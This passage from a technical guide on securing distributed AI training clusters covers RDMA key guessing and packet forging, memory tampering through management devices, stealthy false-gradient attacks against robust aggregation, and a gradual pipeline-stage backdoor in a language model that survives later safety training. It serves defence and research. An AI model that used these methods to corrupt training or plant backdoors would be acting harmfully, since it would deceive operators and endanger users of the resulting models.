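A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the activations that one pipeline stage sends to the next. A 70-billion-parameter model typically represents each token (a piece of text) with 8,192 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for a text of 8,192 tokens take 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 128 MiB. Even if the eight GPUs of a node each send an eighth of this, each message is still 16 MiB.

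A 1 MiB cap would block all of these transfers, but a single cap high enough to allow them would also allow a 128 MiB heartbeat. Control messages and tensors should therefore use separate channels with separate limits.

Tensor limits can be exact, since the model's configuration determines the size of each transfer. The receiver can allocate the right buffer in advance and reject transfers of any other size. But some pipeline software handles texts of varying length by sending the tensor's shape first, and the receiver allocates a buffer to match. As with length fields, this lets the sender control how much memory the receiver allocates, so the receiver should first check the shape against the longest text the run allows.

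Limits can also be too low. Suppose a worker's main memory use peaks at 150 GiB and the operator sets `memory.max` 100 MiB above that. A single peer could push the worker over the limit with four permitted 64 MiB messages, and the kernel would kill the worker. A 1,024-GPU run that then waited for NCCL's ten-minute timeout would lose about 170 GPU-hours, plus any work done since its last checkpoint.

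The limit should therefore exceed the measured peak plus the full message allowance. Operators should measure the peak during a restart and while saving a checkpoint, when memory use is often highest. Receiving control messages in a separate process with its own limit also helps, because a flood then kills that process and leaves the worker running. When an oversized message arrives, the receiver should close the connection and keep running. If rejecting the message raises an unhandled error, an attacker can crash the worker by sending a message over the cap.

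### How RDMA decides what a peer can reach

A program has to register a piece of memory before a network card will serve remote requests for it. Registration normally locks the memory in place and gives the card its addresses and the permissions for peers to read or write it. The card returns a 32-bit number called a remote key, which the program passes to the peers that need access.

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, describe how the card handles a read or write request from a peer:

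1. It verifies the checksums and looks up the connection, using the sender's network address and the destination's connection number.
2. It compares the packet's sequence number with its own count.
3. It checks that this connection may use the supplied key to access the requested address.
4. It reads or writes the memory.

The check in the third step depends on protection domains, which are groups of connections and registered regions. A connection can use a key only for memory in its own domain. If a program puts everything in one domain, any peer that learns or guesses a key can use it.

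Registered memory can be on a GPU. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA, and it lets the network card transfer gradients without first copying them to main memory. It can also give a peer access to the model's parameters. In the example cluster, each GPU computes with 2.19 billion parameters, or about 4.4 GB at two bytes each.

If the replicas shard the optimizer state, each GPU also holds about 820 MB of it (68 million parameters × 12 bytes). Peers have no reason to access this memory during training, so the program should never register it. The program may register it by accident, because some software registers a whole memory pool at once to save time.

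### Research on guessing keys and forging packets

Remote keys would restrict peers well if nobody could guess or intercept them. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) studied this for InfiniBand, a common network for RDMA, and for RoCE, which carries RDMA traffic over Ethernet. It considered attackers both in the network and on the connected machines. The attacks included injecting packets under another machine's identity, accessing memory without permission and denying service.

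Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations in the study. According to the list that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code, many of the ten vulnerabilities make values easier to predict. Keys were not random enough, connection numbers rose steadily, and sequence numbers started from a fixed value. The list also includes the lack of encryption and authentication, the use of one protection domain for all connections, and the difficulty of detecting an attack.

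*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) had already reported part of this. It found that three generations of Mellanox (now NVIDIA) cards, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5, issued remote keys in sequence. A random 32-bit key would have about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who has seen one key in a sequence can guess the next. The study adds that programs often register a few large regions, which makes guessing even easier.

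*NeVerMore* showed that an attacker may not need administrator rights. RDMA packets contain the destination's connection number but not the sender's. An ordinary user on a machine can therefore open a second connection aimed at the same destination, and the receiver cannot distinguish its packets from those from the original connection. The attacker needs to know the destination's connection number, which was predictable on every card the team tested, and the current sequence number.

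Encryption between the two machines does not stop this attack. IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates network packets, protects RoCE traffic from a forger on a third machine, but the local user's packets go through the same encrypted link as the victim's. The attack assumes that both programs share a physical card without virtualization, which could separate them.

Taranov and colleagues also showed that an ordinary user could use up a card's connection resources and prevent other programs on the machine from connecting. Linux control groups can limit how many RDMA objects a group of processes creates, which should contain this attack.

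The local attack is most relevant to the cluster's rollout nodes, where model-written code that can open the RDMA device may be able to forge packets from the worker that launched it. The operator should run that code in a container with no access to the device. If a task needs the network, ordinary sockets will be fast enough.

### Weaknesses that remain on current hardware

Some of these weaknesses are in the packet format, so a newer card does not remove them. NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand describe the keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. Other weaknesses depend on the card or the software, so published tests of keys on ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5 do not show whether ConnectX-7, the card that carries gradients in the example's servers, has the same weaknesses.

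| Weakness | Position on current hardware | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The network protocol does not encrypt or authenticate packets | Still present | Use IPsec on RoCE; on InfiniBand, restrict who can connect |
| Packets omit the sender's connection number | Still present | Keep untrusted programs off the card |
| Predictable remote keys | Confirmed on older cards, so the operator must test newer ones | Expose little memory and invalidate keys after use |
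| Predictable connection numbers | Confirmed on every card in *NeVerMore*, so the operator must test newer ones | Keep untrusted programs off the card |
| One protection domain for all peers | Depends on the software | Create separate domains |

Researchers have proposed more thorough repairs. sRDMA, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, authenticates and encrypts RDMA traffic on the network card, and the team implemented it on programmable cards. Bedrock, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, moves the defense into the network's switches, which authenticate senders, control access and keep logs. Its developers report that data transfers run at RDMA's normal speed, with no changes to network cards, operating systems or libraries. But Bedrock needs programmable switches, so an operator cannot simply turn it on in an existing cluster. The most direct fix, suggested in slides from an OpenFabrics Alliance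 workshop, is to add the sender's connection number to each packet, which would require a new packet format.

NVIDIA claims that the BlueField Astra design in its newest platform lets customers send data through the compute fabric's network cards without any access to the cards' management functions. If so, an attacker who controls the host could no longer reconfigure those cards. The design does not fix the packet format or make the keys secret.

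### Whole tensors, small windows and staging buffers

Exposing less memory can reduce the harm from a stolen or guessed key. The simplest arrangement is to register whole tensors once, when the run starts. Transfers are fast because the card moves data directly to or from its final location. But the keys stay valid for the whole run, and a peer with write access can change live parameters at any time.

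A memory window limits a peer's access to part of a registered memory region. According to NVIDIA's *Optimized Memory Access*, a program first registers a region that permits windows, then allocates a window and binds it to part of the region. The peer receives a key for that part, and the program can invalidate the window after the transfer. With a type 2 window, the key works on only one connection.

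Windows protect memory by being short-lived, covering a small area and being tied to a single connection, not by making the keys hard to guess. Kovalyov (2019), in *IB/mlx5*, a patch for the Linux driver, quotes the InfiniBand specification's format for keys of type 2 windows, in which 24 of the 32 bits are an index. The remaining 8 bits have only 256 possible values.

Changing permissions for every transfer takes time. According to *Patronus* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2023), designers had left systems for sharing memory over RDMA unprotected because they considered such fine-grained permissions impractical. *Patronus* introduced a faster way to manage permissions, but training software would have to change to use something similar.

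Staging buffers keep peers from accessing the tensors directly. The program registers a few small buffers, peers write to those, and the receiver copies the data to its destination. NCCL normally works this way, with buffers of 4 MiB by default. It also has an option to register the program's own tensors directly, which avoids the copy but exposes more memory.

| Arrangement | Memory a peer can reach on one GPU | Cost |
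|---|---|---|
| Whole tensors | Up to 4.4 GB of parameters, for the whole run | No copy |
| Small windows | The part in transit, until the program invalidates the window | Binding and invalidation for each transfer |
| Staging buffers | The buffers only | One copy for each transfer |

The copy usually adds little time if the buffer is on the GPU. Sending 128 MiB over a 400-gigabit link takes about 2.7 milliseconds. A GPU that can move 8 terabytes per second needs about 0.03 milliseconds to copy the same data, which adds roughly 1%. If the buffer is in main memory, the data also has to cross the connection between the CPU and GPU. At 60 gigabytes per second, this takes another 2.2 milliseconds, which nearly doubles the transfer time unless the software overlaps the two steps.

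Staging buffers are therefore a sensible default for this cluster. They also make separate protection domains practical, because each peer can have its own small buffer in its own domain. If the program exposed whole tensors instead, it would have to register the same memory again for every domain.

The receiver has to copy the data out of the staging buffer before checking it. Otherwise, a malicious peer can overwrite the buffer between the check and the copy.

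### Limiting the devices inside a node

Remote keys restrict peers only if the network card enforces them. An attacker who controls the card's firmware can ignore the keys and try to access the host's memory directly. The processor's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can block this. It translates each memory address a device requests and rejects any outside the areas the operating system has assigned to that device.

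Many clusters weaken this protection to make transfers faster. In passthrough mode, the IOMMU gives devices access to all of main memory. On ordinary servers, GPUDirect RDMA often requires the operator to use this mode or disable the IOMMU. A network card and a GPU may also exchange data through a switch on the server's internal bus, so the traffic never reaches the IOMMU. Sending this traffic through the processor restores the check but can slow training considerably.

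One compromise is to allow direct transfers only between each GPU and its dedicated network card. The storage and management cards do not need the speed of direct transfers, so the operator can keep them under strict IOMMU control if the server supports separate settings.

The IOMMU also depends on the host's operating system, which configures what each device may access, so it cannot protect the training job from an attacker who already controls that system. Memory encryption in a TEE can help in that case, but its protection is also incomplete.

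### The Eclypsium demonstration

According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the security company Eclypsium showed in October 2026 how an attacker could use a device inside a server to change an AI model. In the demonstration, on an NVIDIA platform, researchers changed the model's parameters in memory, which greatly increased its estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a user with chest pain received advice from the model to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

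The attacker generally needs network access to a baseboard management controller or a data processing unit (DPU), such as an NVIDIA BlueField card. Certain security settings also have to be off. A DPU that filters a compromised host's traffic can therefore also give an attacker access to the host's memory.

Needing such access makes the attack harder but not far-fetched. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one controller's firmware and developed nine working exploits. Attackers may also have easier ways in. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, calls the host the easiest target.

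NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. An IOMMU with strict settings fits that description, although the published reply does not name one. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), on Eclypsium's website, reports that NVIDIA partnered on the demonstration, so the company was not simply defending itself against a hostile report. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

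Eclypsium altered a model that was answering users, not one in training. The same access would probably work on a training node, but the effects would differ. In mixed-precision training, the optimizer recalculates the 16-bit parameters from its 32-bit copies at every step. An attacker who changed only the 16-bit values would distort one step's gradients before the next update overwrote the change. A change to the 32-bit copies would last, and if the optimizer state were sharded, it would reach every replica.

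### Checking the limits on a live node

A limit set in a configuration file may still fail, because a container may start outside its intended control group or a library update may begin registering whole tensors. Operators can inspect most settings while training runs, but should try to exceed the limits only on an idle node with the same configuration, because some of these tests crash processes or break connections.

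- **Message caps.** Announce a message one byte over the cap, then send a compressed one that expands past it. The receiver should reject both with almost no change in its memory use. Then open one request more than the caller's allowance.
- **Control groups.** Find the worker's actual group in `/proc`, and read `memory.max` there and in every parent group, because the lowest value applies. The file `memory.events` counts the processes that the kernel has killed for lack of memory.
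- **Registered memory.** The command `rdma resource show mr` lists registered regions and, on most drivers, their sizes and owners. If the design uses staging buffers, a region of several gigabytes deserves an explanation.
- **Remote access.** From a test peer, request an address just past the end of a region, reuse a key after its window has closed, and try a valid key from another protection domain. The card should refuse all three.
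- **Key predictability.** Register a few hundred regions, record their keys, restart the node and repeat. Keys that rise in sequence or return in the same order are easy to guess.
- **IOMMU.** Linux lists a type for each device group under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups`, and `identity` means passthrough. On a test node, also try to read memory from the DPU that the host never assigned to it.

The remote tests provide better evidence than the local readings, which a compromised host can falsify. None of the tests can show whether someone has already changed the memory. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists unauditable accesses among RDMA's basic security problems. A peer's write creates no event for the receiving program, so the receiving node's logs may contain no record of it after an incident.

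## Limiting the effect of false gradients

Even when peers can call only approved methods and write only to staging buffers, a hijacked worker can still put any numbers in those buffers. If the training software averages the gradients, one hijacked worker can control the result.

Research on this problem usually assumes that each worker computes a complete gradient. In the example cluster, a replica of four nodes does this, so each replica corresponds to one worker. One hijacked node can spoil its whole replica's gradient, so an attacker with one node should count as one bad replica out of 32, and an attacker with five nodes in five different replicas should count as five bad replicas.

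### Why averaging fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector it likes. Suppose replicas 1 to 31 send honest gradients and the attacker, replica 32, wants the average to be U. It sends

g₃₂ = 32U − (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₃₁)

The honest gradients cancel out of the sum, which leaves 32U, and dividing by 32 gives U.

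Giving suspicious replicas less weight does not help, because the attacker can send larger gradients to make up for it. Only a weight of zero stops the attack, and to assign it, the operator has to know which replica is compromised.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other 31 gradients before sending its own. An attacker who doesn't know them can do nearly as well by sending a very large gradient. Suppose every honest gradient has a norm (length as a vector) of at most 1, and the attacker sends one with a norm of 1,000. The false gradient contributes 1,000/32 = 31.25 to the average, while the 31 honest ones together contribute at most 31/32, or about 0.97.

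### Clipping before the average

Many training programs already clip gradients, which means shortening any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. They normally do this after averaging, to keep an unusual batch from causing a huge update. In the example, clipping would shorten the average from a norm of roughly 31 to 1, but the average would still point within two degrees of the attacker's chosen direction. The update might also not look suspicious, because its length would be ordinary.

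Clipping each replica's gradient before averaging works much better. With a limit of 1, the formula is

clip(g) = g × min(1, 1/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the norm. The honest gradients stay as they are. The false gradient now has a norm of at most 1, as does the honest gradient it replaced, so the two differ by at most 2. The average therefore moves by at most 2/32 = 0.0625 per step, or 2f/32 with f bad replicas.

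This bound gives less protection than it seems to, because the average of many gradients is often much shorter than any one of them. If the honest gradients had a norm of 1 and were pure random noise, their average would have a norm of about 1/√32, or 0.18. Noise also partly cancels from one step to the next, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction at every step. After T steps, the attacker's contributions add up to T/32 and the noise to about √(T/32). The two are equal after 32 steps. After 3,200 steps, the attacker's total is 100 and the noise is about 10.

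Clipping before averaging prevents a sudden takeover but not a slow one. The limit also needs adjusting as gradient norms change during training, since a low limit distorts honest gradients and a high one gives the attacker more influence over the average. The clipping has to happen outside the sending worker, because a hijacked worker won't clip its own gradients.

### Four replacements for the average

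Robust aggregation rules go further by comparing the gradients with one another. Four of the best known work as follows, for n replicas of which f are bad:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter, take the middle one of the n values.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, sort the n values, discard the f largest and the f smallest, and average the remaining n − 2f.
- **Krum.** Give each gradient a score, s(i) = Σ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 gradients nearest to gᵢ. Use the gradient with the lowest score and discard all the others.
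- **Centered clipping.** Start from a reference vector v, usually the previous step's result, and limit how far each gradient can pull away from it: v_new = v + (1/n) Σ(gᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖). The designer chooses the limit τ.

| Rule | Number of bad replicas tolerated | In the example (n = 32) | What else the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 15 | Honest values spread evenly around their mean |
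| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 15 | A good upper estimate of f |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 14 | Little noise compared with the true gradient |
| Centered clipping | f ≤ n/10 (proved) | 3 | A suitable τ and noise with limited variance |

No rule can give a general guarantee once half the replicas are bad. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that raises Krum's tolerance to that limit.

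These maximum numbers are a poor guide to how good the result is. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares rules by a robustness coefficient, which limits the squared error as a multiple of the honest gradients' variance. Without constant factors, the paper's formulas give coefficients of about 0.034 for the trimmed mean, 1.03 for Krum and 1.07 for the median when one replica in 32 is bad. With 15 bad replicas, the trimmed mean's coefficient rises to about 64. A designer who expects one or two hijacked nodes should therefore choose a rule that does well at that number, even if it does badly near its maximum.

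Krum's noise requirement is also strict. For 32 replicas, one of them bad, Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires a replica's typical error to be less than about an eighth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the error, but halving it requires a batch four times as large. Krum uses only one replica's gradient at each step and discards the other 31, although some variants average several of the best-scoring gradients.

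The formal guarantee for centered clipping is weak in a different way. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the rule and proved that its squared error is at most about 4,000 × (f/n) × ρ², where f/n is the share of bad workers and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. For one bad replica in 32, that limit is 125ρ², which is far too large to be reassuring. The proof does show that the error shrinks along with the share of bad workers, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant. Experiments support the rule better than the theorem does.

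### A small numerical case

Consider five replicas training a model with only two parameters. Four of them send honest gradients:

- A: (1.0, 0.0)
- B: (0.8, 0.2)
- C: (1.2, 0.1)
- D: (0.9, −0.1)

The honest replicas' gradients average (0.975, 0.05). The hijacked replica, E, sends (−20, 20), which changes the plain average to (−3.22, 4.04). The first parameter would then move in the wrong direction.

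The trimmed mean with f = 1 handles each parameter separately. For the first parameter, the sorted values are −20, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Discarding −20 and 1.2 leaves an average of 0.9. For the second, discarding −0.1 and 20 leaves 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.1. The result is (0.9, 0.1), which is close to the honest average.

Krum adds up each gradient's squared distances to its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbors:

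| Gradient | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | D (0.02), C (0.05) | 0.07 |
| B | A (0.08), D (0.10) | 0.18 |
| C | A (0.05), D (0.13) | 0.18 |
| D | A (0.02), B (0.10) | 0.12 |
| E | B (824.68), D (840.82) | 1,665.50 |

It selects A, so the result is (1.0, 0.0).

If E instead sends (0.8, 0.2), the same gradient as B, the trimmed mean is again (0.9, 0.1). E has moved the result as far as it did with (−20, 20), but no outlier test would flag this gradient.

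### Attacks that stay within normal variation

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into a general attack. The bad workers all send the same vector, which differs from the mean in every parameter by a modest multiple z of that parameter's standard deviation. Some honest workers' values will be even further from the mean in the same direction, so the false values look normal and can become the median.

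The attacker needs enough of these honest outliers to form a majority together with the bad workers. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are bad, so two honest outliers complete the majority, and z can be as high as 1.75 if the values are normally distributed. Applying the same formula to 32 replicas gives 1.53 for 15 bad replicas, 0.58 for eight and zero for one. A single hijacked replica can therefore shift the median very little. Krum is more vulnerable because it selects a single gradient, so the attacker only has to submit the one it selects.

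The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the workers it controls, without seeing the honest workers' data, as long as all the workers draw on the same kind of data.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of the workers bad and z = 1, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging. The defenses made this attack more damaging because averaging dilutes a small false value, while the other rules may select it.

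The same method can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. With 12 of 51 workers compromised and shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger under each of the three defenses, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%. The researchers thought a team training a new model might not notice this drop.

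Averaging is still unsafe because one huge gradient defeats it. In another experiment, with stronger settings on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging.

In another attack, inner-product manipulation, the bad workers send the average of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1. Each false gradient is short, so clipping has no effect on it, but it points against the direction of learning.

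### When honest gradients differ

Differences between the workers' data can also make false gradients harder to detect. If one honest worker trains on computer code and the others on news articles, its gradient may look like an outlier. A rule strict enough to reject every false gradient will also reject some honest ones.

Allouah and colleagues explain that, because of this, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/n) × G², even after unlimited training. Here G² measures how much the honest workers' average gradients differ from one another. Their method, nearest-neighbor mixing, replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest gradients (itself included) before applying a rule such as the median. It achieves the best possible dependence on f/n, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

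The operator of a single cluster controls how data is distributed. If the data loader shuffles the whole dataset before dividing it among the replicas, G should be close to zero. Assigning each replica its own language or source would be convenient for storage, but it would make an attacker's false gradients harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Even when the data is shuffled, some aggregation rules can discard honest gradients from rare examples. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before it. There were no attackers, and all 16 workers drew on the same shuffled data. The median-based rules and Krum still reached only about 75% accuracy, which was the share of the data in the two most common classes. Most gradients came from those classes, so the rules treated the rest as outliers. The trimmed mean and centered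 clipping did not have this problem.

This result is a serious concern for language models because their training text contains many rare words and subjects. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore advise caution when using the median or Krum for language tasks. Large batches help because each replica's gradient then covers a wider mix of examples.

### Using each worker's history

All the rules so far can judge a gradient by the current step alone, which helps an attacker who makes small, consistent changes. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps can be left with a permanent error. Their proof requires more bad workers for longer runs. For runs of 1,000 steps or more, it requires more than half of the example's 32 replicas to be bad, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this cluster, although the mechanism behind it still does.

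Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten steps. Noise from different steps partly cancels, so the random differences between honest workers shrink. An attacker's consistent push does not shrink, so it stands out more. The variance between honest workers falls to around a tenth at β = 0.9 and a hundredth at β = 0.99. The standard deviation therefore falls to about a third and a tenth, and the room for an attacker to hide inside the normal range shrinks in the same proportion.

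In the experiments, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five of them were attackers in most tests, and 11 were in the test of inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. With centered clipping, accuracy under the two subtle attacks was very close to accuracy without attackers.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes this combination of worker momentum and a robust rule as the leading approach, but notes a weakness when the set of bad workers changes. A worker that becomes honest again keeps sending updates influenced by its earlier false gradients until they fade from its running average. An operator who replaces a hijacked node should therefore also reset the momentum of its replica.

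With worker momentum, each replica keeps a running average of its own gradients, while the momentum inside Adam follows the combined gradient. The replicas cannot shard these averages among themselves. Storing them at four bytes per number would add about 8.75 GB per GPU in the example cluster. Worker momentum also changes what Adam receives, so the training team would have to retune the optimizer.

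### Tests on language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Tests on language models are more recent and mainly involve federated fine-tuning, in which several organizations adapt an existing model without sharing their data.

The rules with the strongest guarantees require a lot of computation. Some must find the direction in which the gradients vary most, which is impractical to do exactly with billions of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a strong rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input. The paper reports that the rule neutralized many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

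In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) tested a fast rule called RandEigen while fine-tuning Pythia, Qwen and LLaMA models. They wanted to let data owners leave a statistical mark in a model, to prove later that it was trained on their data. RandEigen removed most existing marks, but the mark survived when the team adjusted the marked updates to look more like ordinary ones. In a Qwen model, the mark was weak when marked data made up 3.3% of the total (p = 0.018) and clear at 13.3% (p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹).

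This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because a watermark is not a backdoor. But it suggests that in language models, as in small image models, a participant can get small, consistent changes past a modern robust rule, and that these changes add up. Huang and colleagues also found that shortening a marked update was not enough to hide it, because RandEigen could still detect its unusual direction.

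These tests were much smaller than a large pre-training run. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) used models of about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters on a workstation with one GPU. The example's model is almost 60 times larger than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers, but they were checking the messages between pipeline stages rather than testing ways to combine gradients. They cite reports that frontier models such as GPT-4 needed tens of thousands of GPUs.

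Fine-tuning also differs from pre-training, which starts from random parameters and lasts much longer. A slow attack would have more time to build up during pre-training, so a rule tested on a short fine-tuning job may not hold for a three-month run.

### All-reduce reveals only the sum

Even a good aggregation rule is difficult to install in an ordinary training cluster, because it needs the individual gradients. In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring, and each one adds its own numbers to a running total and passes the total on. Almost every message therefore combines several gradients, and a rule that takes the median of 32 values can't calculate it from their sum.

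The obvious solution, sending every gradient to every GPU that holds the same part of the model, would nearly fill each GPU's memory. In the example cluster, 32 GPUs hold each part, and each GPU's gradient takes up 4.375 GB at two bytes per number, so every GPU would need to store 140 GB of gradients. Training without sharding already takes 35 GB of each GPU's 180 GB, including the GPU's own gradient, so less than 10 GB would remain for everything else.

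A better solution is to divide the work by position. Each of the 32 GPUs aggregates 1/32 of the positions, a slice of about 137 MB. It collects that slice from the other 31 GPUs, applies the rule and sends back the result.

| Method | Extra memory per GPU | Data received per GPU and step | Time on a 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary all-reduce | Small buffers | 8.5 GB | 0.17 seconds |
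| Every gradient to every GPU | 136 GB | 136 GB | 2.7 seconds |
| Slice by slice | 4.2 GB | 8.5 GB | 0.17 seconds |

Working slice by slice moves no more data than an efficient all-reduce. The times assume the link is fully used, and real software would take longer, particularly if it were less well tuned than NCCL.

The median and trimmed mean fit this arrangement because they treat each parameter separately. Krum and clipping by total norm need the whole gradient, but squared norms and squared distances are sums over all the parameters, so the aggregators can each compute their part and add the parts together. For Krum, they exchange one number for each of the 496 pairs of replicas.

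Bucketing also reduces the amount of data, by averaging the replicas' gradients in random groups and comparing only the group averages. Eight groups of four would need 35 GB per GPU instead of 140 GB. But one bad replica corrupts its group's average, so bad replicas in four different groups can defeat the median. Allouah and colleagues criticize bucketing because an unlucky grouping can leave it much less robust than the underlying rule.

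Dividing up the work creates a new problem, because a hijacked GPU can falsify the result of the aggregation. It can collect 32 honest slices, ignore them, and send back arbitrary numbers. Robust aggregation protects the cluster only against false inputs, so it would not prevent this.

### Checking the aggregators

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that checks both. They had volunteers in mind, who pool their computers over the internet and have no central server they all trust. Each step goes as follows:

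1. Every peer computes a gradient from a batch that a public random seed determines, so any other peer could repeat the calculation.
2. It splits the gradient into n slices and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each. It can no longer change a slice without the others noticing.
3. It sends each slice to that slice's aggregator, which combines the n versions with centered clipping. The aggregator publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
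4. The peers jointly generate a random number that none of them could have predicted, and derive a random direction z from it.
5. Each peer takes the difference between its own slice and the aggregator's result, clips it, and publishes how far it points along z.
6. The peers add up these numbers. If the aggregator did its job, the total is zero.

The last step works because the protocol repeats centered clipping until the result stops changing. At that point the clipped differences cancel exactly:

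Σ(gᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0

A false result breaks this balance unless its error has no component along z. The aggregator can't choose such an error deliberately, because it must commit to its result before it learns z. Accomplices could publish false numbers to make the total zero, but an honest aggregator can catch them because it has everyone's slices and can redo the calculation.

The zero test shows only that the aggregator correctly combined the gradients it received. To catch false gradients, the protocol chooses random validators at each step. Each validator recomputes one randomly chosen peer's gradient and compares the hashes. If the validator reports a mismatch, all the other peers repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong. The risk of being banned discourages validators from making false accusations.

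The extra traffic is small. Each peer handles about as much gradient data as in an efficient all-reduce, plus an amount that grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model.

The team first tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. With strong clipping, one validator was enough to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", where recovery took two. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Without an attack, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by 0.6% on average. The model failed to train at all with the ordinary median, even without an attack.

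They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with only about 18 million parameters. In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious and four served as validators at each step. The peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with the attack-free run after about 150 steps. The team tried only two attacks at this size, with one run each. They did not try "A Little Is Enough" or inner-product manipulation on the language model at any size, because both would have required the attackers to exchange extra data at every step.

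On 16 machines, centered clipping took less than 3% of the time for a training step, and less than 4% during an attack. These figures do not include the validators, which do no training while they check other machines. Two validators out of 16 machines use an eighth of the computing power. Each step also took more than 28 seconds, so the same delay would be a larger share of the shorter steps on a faster cluster.

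The protocol suits a data center in some respects. All the nodes can read the same training data, which the protocol requires, and a well-protected coordinator could simplify the protocol by collecting the hashes and drawing the random numbers. In the example cluster, a validator would have to be a complete replica of 32 GPUs, so one validator per step would use about 3% of the cluster. A replica that cheated at every step would have about a 4% chance of going unchecked for 100 steps.

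An attacker can cheat less often to avoid detection. Gorbunov and colleagues tested attackers that sent false gradients only every tenth step. The attacks lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at their peak, and one validator was enough for training to recover from all of them.

Comparing hashes works only if two machines produce exactly the same bits, and GPUs often don't because they may add numbers in a different order each time. The training software would have to enforce a fixed order, which would slow training somewhat. The zero test also checks only the combined gradient, so catching a shard owner that falsifies its parameters would require another check.

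## Checking work that averaging cannot protect

Robust aggregation applies only to the gradients that replicas average. It does not protect the activations a pipeline stage sends directly to the next stage, the parameters a shard owner sends directly to the other replicas, or the transcripts a rollout worker adds directly to the training data, so another machine has to check them.

### A backdoor from one pipeline stage

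An attacker who controls one pipeline stage can plant a backdoor without visibly disrupting training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on finance conversations. They split it into four stages of four layers, each on a different node. The attacker controlled only the second stage and had no direct access to the training text or the model's output.

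Before the run, the attacker trained a backdoored version of this stage, starting from the same public model and leaving the other stages unchanged. During fine-tuning, the attacker added the resulting parameter changes in ten small portions, 25 steps apart. The loss on held-out text stayed almost the same as in a clean run, so an operator monitoring the loss would have had no warning.

The team then gave the finished model harmful requests and used Llama Guard, another model, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. Adding a trigger word to the requests reduced the share of safe replies from 80% to 6%. A model fine-tuned without the attack also gave unsafe replies about 20% of the time, so the attack does not account for all the unsafe replies.

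Later safety training removed only part of the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of the harmful requests. When the attacker added all the changes at the start instead of gradually, the same safety training erased the backdoor. Safety training at the end of a run therefore does not reliably undo a gradual attack.

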